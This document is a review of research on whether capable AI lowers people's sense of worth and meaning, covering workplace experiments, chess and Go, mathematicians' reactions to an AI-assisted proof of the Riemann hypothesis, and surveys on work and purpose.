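Kim and McGill did not test how people see themselves. They suggest that employees who work beside humanlike machines might come to accept dehumanizing conditions or value their own human qualities more.

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found some evidence for the more hopeful possibility. They asked people about agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) before and after showing them responses from a language model. Afterward, participants rated their own agency and experience higher but considered both less uniquely human.

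According to a summary by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* studied 133 adults, with an average age of 40, who read examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. The summary suggests that people may protect themselves by playing down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with their own minds.

The fall in perceived uniqueness is the most direct experimental evidence of human exceptionalism declining. It came with higher opinions of people's own minds, contrary to the expectation that the two would fall together. The decline does not contradict the AI Effect, because someone can decide that love is more essential to being human while becoming less sure that only humans feel it.

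The experiment compared people's later answers with their earlier ones, so answering the same questions twice may account for some of the change. A person can rate their mind as highly capable and still feel that it no longer matters much.

### Working with AI

Testing the role explanation requires people who share work with AI, or at least believe they do, because reading about a machine or watching it dance doesn't change anyone's job.

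In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half believed that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half believed that AI software had. The AI label reduced how meaningful they found the task by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a tiny effect (0.07 standard deviations). Neither country's result was statistically significant on its own.

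The label had a clearer effect on effort. About 26% of all participants offered their own slogan, and the AI label lowered the chance of this by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the overall rate. The drop was mainly among Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge that Abel and Johnson found an effect in the opposite direction. In their experiment, people who believed ChatGPT had written a story typed 19% more words in a later transcription task, though only those who had chosen to work for the story's ending took part.

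Participants in the slogan experiment were less willing to contribute when the slogans were supposedly written by AI. They also rated those slogans as worse on average, so feeling outclassed is unlikely to be the reason. The experiment did not test the role explanation either, because participants had the same role in both groups. The researchers suggest that people saw less point in contributing when a machine had already done the creative part.

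Several experiments that Nikolova and colleagues review did vary the role, by asking people to imagine a job. Zhang and Amos (2026) ran three, with 702 Americans in all, comparing creative work done without AI, writing prompts for an AI, and correcting an AI's output. Participants found both kinds of AI work less meaningful, largely because they expected less autonomy and less use of their skills. Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) found that people expected more meaning when they took part in decisions than when they only supervised an automated system. These results are good evidence for the role explanation as an account of what people *expect* to feel.

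Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked participants to recall one creative work they had made with AI and one they had made without it. In a sample of 250 British adults, participants rated how authentic they had felt at an average of 6.21 out of 7 for the unaided work and 4.97 for the AI-assisted work, a large difference (0.88 standard deviations of the paired differences). Average ratings for the AI-assisted work were also lower for positive feelings (4.56 versus 5.47) and for intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake (4.21 versus 4.81), but higher for guilt (1.84 versus 1.41). Results were similar in an earlier sample of 201 Americans.

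Here too, participants thought the AI-assisted work was worse, in both quality and creativity. They seemed to miss seeing themselves in the result. The biggest weakness is that participants chose when to use AI, and people may save it for projects they care less about. Carson and colleagues found that the kinds of work were broadly similar with and without AI, but "writing" includes both a birthday poem for a sister and one for a colleague, which a person may not care about equally.

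Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, report four experiments in which 3,562 participants did ordinary office tasks such as drafting emails. The researchers assigned some people to use ChatGPT for the first task and then do a second one alone, while others worked alone throughout. Moving from AI to solo work reduced intrinsic motivation by 11% and increased boredom by 20%, according to Fortune (2025). People also felt more in control once they no longer had the AI. The increased sense of control fits the role explanation, but the loss of motivation fits it less well, since these people had just regained the leading role. Perhaps they found writing an email themselves dull after seeing AI do it in seconds.

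In two online experiments by Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), participants felt less control in a shared task when they believed an artificial agent could also act. If this carries over to real jobs, workers would feel less in control even when an available AI was idle.

Students often react differently. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* reviews several studies in which AI tools increased motivation. In one, Iranian students of English who had help from ChatGPT became more accurate writers and more motivated learners than a comparison group. A student who uses AI to improve their English still does the learning, whereas AI may take over the interesting part of an office worker's task.

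### Longer exposure and direct measures of worth

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and measured reactions immediately. Kim and McGill say only that brief exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships (2025)* reports that repeated use of an AI that sought a relationship with its users raised their belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 percentage points. A single session raised it by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment did not measure views of humans, but if people credit machines with more feeling the longer they use them, the mechanism Kim and McGill describe might also grow stronger.

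Effects can also fade. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which access to ChatGPT for writing tasks raised professionals' job satisfaction, but the gain had disappeared two weeks later.

Authenticity, motivation and a sense of control are related to people's sense of worth, but someone can be bored at work without doubting that they matter. Kim and McGill came closer to measuring worth in Study 2, where they asked whether the robot seemed to "lessen the value of human existence" or made "people like me less important". They used the answers only to check that feelings of threat did not explain their main result. Researchers could ask the same questions of people who work with AI for several months, separately varying how good the AI is and whether it or the person leads. That would test the comparison and role explanations against each other.

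## Evidence from surveys and from fields where AI outperforms experts

Experiments can capture how people react to a capable machine within minutes. Machines have played better than the best humans for almost thirty years in chess and ten in Go. That is long enough to show whether people still care about a skill after a machine surpasses the best of them, which mathematicians have only just begun to find out in their own field.

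### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a free program on a phone can beat any human player. People have kept playing chess anyway. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Membership overstates the number of players, since many people stop using their accounts, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many beginners in 2020. Nobody knows how popular chess would be if the programs had stayed weak. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that people give up a skill once a machine does it better.

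The best players kept their standing too. Online broadcasts usually show a chess program's running evaluation of the game, so even beginners can see when the world champion blunders, and they still watch. Tournaments ban players from consulting these programs, and an accusation of cheating can damage a career. Such rules make sense only because people want to know what a human can do unaided.

Lee Sedol's retirement from Go is the best-known reaction of the opposite kind. Lee said that he could no longer be at the top, and he told The New York Times in 2024 that he had stopped enjoying the game. But he was 36 when he retired and had been in dispute with South Korea's Go association for three years, so AlphaGo may not have been the only reason. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo 3–0 in 2017, kept competing.

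Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play rose markedly after superhuman programs such as AlphaGo appeared. Players also departed from familiar sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be good. The programs seem to have helped professionals break some old habits. However, the study measured how well people played, and Lee's case shows that a player can enjoy the game less even with better teachers.

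Games, like sport, may be a poor guide to other work because their value lies in the contest between people, and nobody outside needs the result. People can also play a game again after a machine wins, but a mathematician who hoped to be the first to prove a theorem permanently loses that chance when a machine proves it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

When AI agents solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the result to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. The Riemann hypothesis, a more famous problem from 1859, followed two months later. It implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known formula.

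Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In March, Klowden and Tao described AI-written proofs with mistakes as basic as treating all odd numbers as prime. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That same month, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis, and that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

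Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20. Alpöge had noticed that a result OpenAI published in October resembled Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. That method depends on functions that equal zero many times over at certain points, a property called multiplicity that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and steered the search toward a similar situation in the full problem.

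From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is Claude's proposal to replace multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link would replace one unit of multiplicity, and the chain for a sum over numbers up to X would have √X links. Alpöge says there were dozens of such moments. He also admits to "little mastery" of some of the mathematics involved, and he paraphrases Claude's own summary for the parts where Claude was the expert.

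The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate machine checks of the 175,187 files finished without errors the next day. But people could not yet explain the argument. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

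This is the closest real case to the framework's row for AI as an Expert, where the AI leads and the human guides. In earlier AI-assisted mathematics, people were often more firmly in charge. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes four mathematicians who gave a system called AlphaEvolve a new problem every day or two and learned to write better prompts for it. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known results for 23 of 67 problems. Alpöge also chose the problem and the opening strategy, but then followed Claude into mathematics he did not know well.

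Alpöge writes about Claude's lead with delight and expects "joy and wonder" to follow, though he also reports "a loss of a principal guiding light" because he had planned since his student days to work on this problem. If becoming the assistant lowers people's sense of worth, as the role explanation holds, his should have fallen. But he is one person, he works for the company that makes Claude, and his name is on the most celebrated proof in decades. A graduate student checking an AI's lemmas might feel very differently about being the assistant.

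### How mathematicians describe the loss

Many other mathematicians were already grieving by then. On October 6 OpenAI had released more than 700 manuscripts covering nearly 400 families of problems. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) recounts that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said his crying had woken his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research", he said. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University told Thompson that he felt exhilarated on some days and disoriented on others, and spoke of "enormous grief". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) also found grief and anger, along with a "desperate search for fresh ideas".

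Mathematicians who have written about this describe different losses, and for some the loss is the activity itself. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), the author recalls staring at a blank sheet of paper and exploring the unknown "by only using your mind", and doubts that anyone would stay in the profession without enjoying that process. The author feels both excitement and grief as AI changes it. This fits the role explanation well, because what a person enjoys about research depends on which parts of it they still do.

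Comparison with machines also matters to people who never use them. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, discuss "AI vegan" papers, which are written without any AI. Such a paper now raises questions that nobody would have asked a few years ago, including whether an AI could have done the work better. The mathematician's role is the same as before, but everyone now knows that AI is an alternative, and Hadari and Koberda think this inevitably takes some of the romance out of the paper.

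One of the two also describes reviewing a paper that he suspected an AI had written entirely. It made him uneasy, though not because of plagiarism or doubts about the results, and he had no objection to AI in research. They conclude that part of the trouble is that a proof used to be evidence that somebody had understood something. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, adds that mathematicians attach theorems to people, as in "Noether's theorem" or "Hilbert space", although the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on who found it. AI spreads a theorem's origins across models, libraries of formal proofs and institutions, so a theorem can be true and well proved without belonging to anyone in particular.

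A few writers go further. Hampshire, in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, reports "a profound spiritual crisis" and days of "screaming internally". Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that machines have been better at sums for decades and asks whether they are now better at pure mathematical reasoning too. Pagel's question comes closest to human exceptionalism, but it is about mathematicians, and neither writer suggests that human lives have become less important.

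Others facing the same results feel no such loss. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026), a post on his blog about computer-checked mathematics, Buzzard is "extremely excited" about the future of the field, though he notices that many colleagues are upset. He had been leading an effort to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and his previous post was titled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it". He was still excited a month after an AI overtook him at his own project. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" that has helped him understand ideas he cares about, but adds the qualification "at this stage in my career". That may matter a good deal, because an established mathematician can enjoy the tool without needing to make a name by proving things first.

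Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks the anxiety is legitimate but attached to "the wrong loss", because theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematical work and its real product is human understanding. McBurnett reports that Terence Tao likewise wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof of them. With 17 million lines of Lean to digest, people would have plenty to do. This is less comforting if AI also becomes better at explaining, and mathematicians who loved discovering results would have to settle for explaining them.

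Hadari and Koberda consider a harsher case, in which humans can never reach the frontier of mathematics, even with AI's help. They argue that the value of human intellectual life can't depend on being indispensable. In their view, people flourish by reasoning and understanding, even when someone else already knows the answer, and each generation owes the next the chance to learn how. This is a good reason for a society to keep teaching mathematics, but it is less help to a researcher whose sense of worth came from being needed.

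### The Leiden Declaration

Much of what mathematicians said as a profession predates the autumn's results. In *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) set out the values they think AI threatens and how to protect them. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by the end of August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

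The declaration by Alper and colleagues responded to AI as it stood in May 2026. They worried about plausible but wrong proofs, models that draw on people's work without crediting them, and technology companies steering research toward problems AI can solve. Hampshire calls the declaration "a well-muffled scream" with a "painfully obvious absence". It says little about what purpose mathematicians would serve if AI's proofs were correct.

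The declaration does defend a special place for humans in authorship. It calls on mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship" by giving credit and responsibility only to people. There are legal and practical reasons for this, because nobody can hold a program accountable for a mistake. But a rule about credit doesn't determine who had the ideas, and readers will judge that for themselves whatever name appears on the final paper. Alpöge openly credits Claude with the decisive ideas.

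These accounts can't establish what caused the grief, because several things could have. In October mathematicians learned that AI could outdo them, and in the same week a company released more results than they could read, largely outside the usual system of seminars and journals. Some also feared for their students' careers. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and joined OpenAI's safety team, already expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, as he told Understanding AI for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. People who feel strongly are also more likely to publish an essay, so the essays can't show how common the grief is.

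### Surveys on meaning and identity

Surveys reach more people, but most measure whether respondents worry about AI, and that worry could be about anything from losing a job to human extinction. Only a few include questions about meaning or identity.

The most direct survey evidence is *Being Human in 2035*, which Elon University published in April 2025. Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie asked about 300 technology experts how AI would change 12 human traits and capacities by 2035. More experts expected harm than benefit for nine of the 12, including people's sense of identity and purpose and their confidence in their own abilities. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. Anderson and Rainie invited the experts rather than sampling at random, so the results describe only those who answered. The answers are also predictions about other people, not reports of what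 the experts themselves have felt.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. In one, near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives. In another, it leaves most people economically powerless. For each scenario on the list, more than 30% of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. AI Impacts sensibly asked about meaning and money separately, but both scenarios begin with people losing their work, so neither could capture a loss of worth among people who keep working.

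The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 whether AI would improve or worsen certain human abilities. For thinking creatively, 53% said worsen and 16% said improve. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. These answers show that many Americans expect AI to make people worse at things that matter to them. Someone could expect that without thinking that people will matter less because a machine is better, or the reverse.

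*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites another American poll, in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. This is the most relevant of these results to human worth. It suggests that many Americans tie dignity to having a job, which doesn't require outperforming every other person or machine. A cleaner or a bus driver can meet that standard today, and would stop meeting it only if the job disappeared.

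### Income, role and worth

If AI takes someone's job, they may lose their income, their place in society and their belief that they matter, all at once. The framework lists displacement, ennui and the decline of human exceptionalism separately, so it would be a mistake to count one person's unhappiness as evidence for all three. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind review research on people who already live without ordinary jobs, which helps to separate these risks.

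Unemployment lowers mental health and life satisfaction by more than the lost pay can explain, and the damage grows the longer people are out of work. Studies of mass layoffs and factory closures support a causal link, because a closure puts people out of work regardless of their mental health. Most lottery winners keep working even after large wins, so people evidently get something from work besides money.

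Some of that is a respectable place in society. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even though their income and daily routine stay the same, because they are no longer expected to have a job and are seen as having earned a rest. Retirees in general do well if they chose to stop working, though they may lose a little of their sense of purpose, which volunteering and other activities help to replace. That loss is the nearest thing in the review to ennui, and it is much milder than the harm of being laid off.

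None of these groups left work because a machine did it better. The retired teacher and the lottery winner can still believe that people do the job best. The review therefore gives good evidence about displacement and some about ennui, but it can't show whether machine superiority adds a further harm. Its findings do suggest how the harms might differ. Chan and colleagues expect the old duty to work to weigh most heavily on people without jobs while others still have them. If nearly everyone stopped working, the shame might fade, but that alone wouldn't stop people from knowing that machines are better at everything.

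Duminil-Copin's tears are poor evidence of the ordinary harms of unemployment, because a Fields medalist with a secure post is unlikely to lose his salary or professional title soon. They could still reflect the loss of a role, since discovering theorems was the part of the job that mattered most to many mathematicians. To distinguish that from a loss of worth, researchers would need to follow mathematicians over several years and compare those who still lead their own research with those who mainly check and explain what AI has found.
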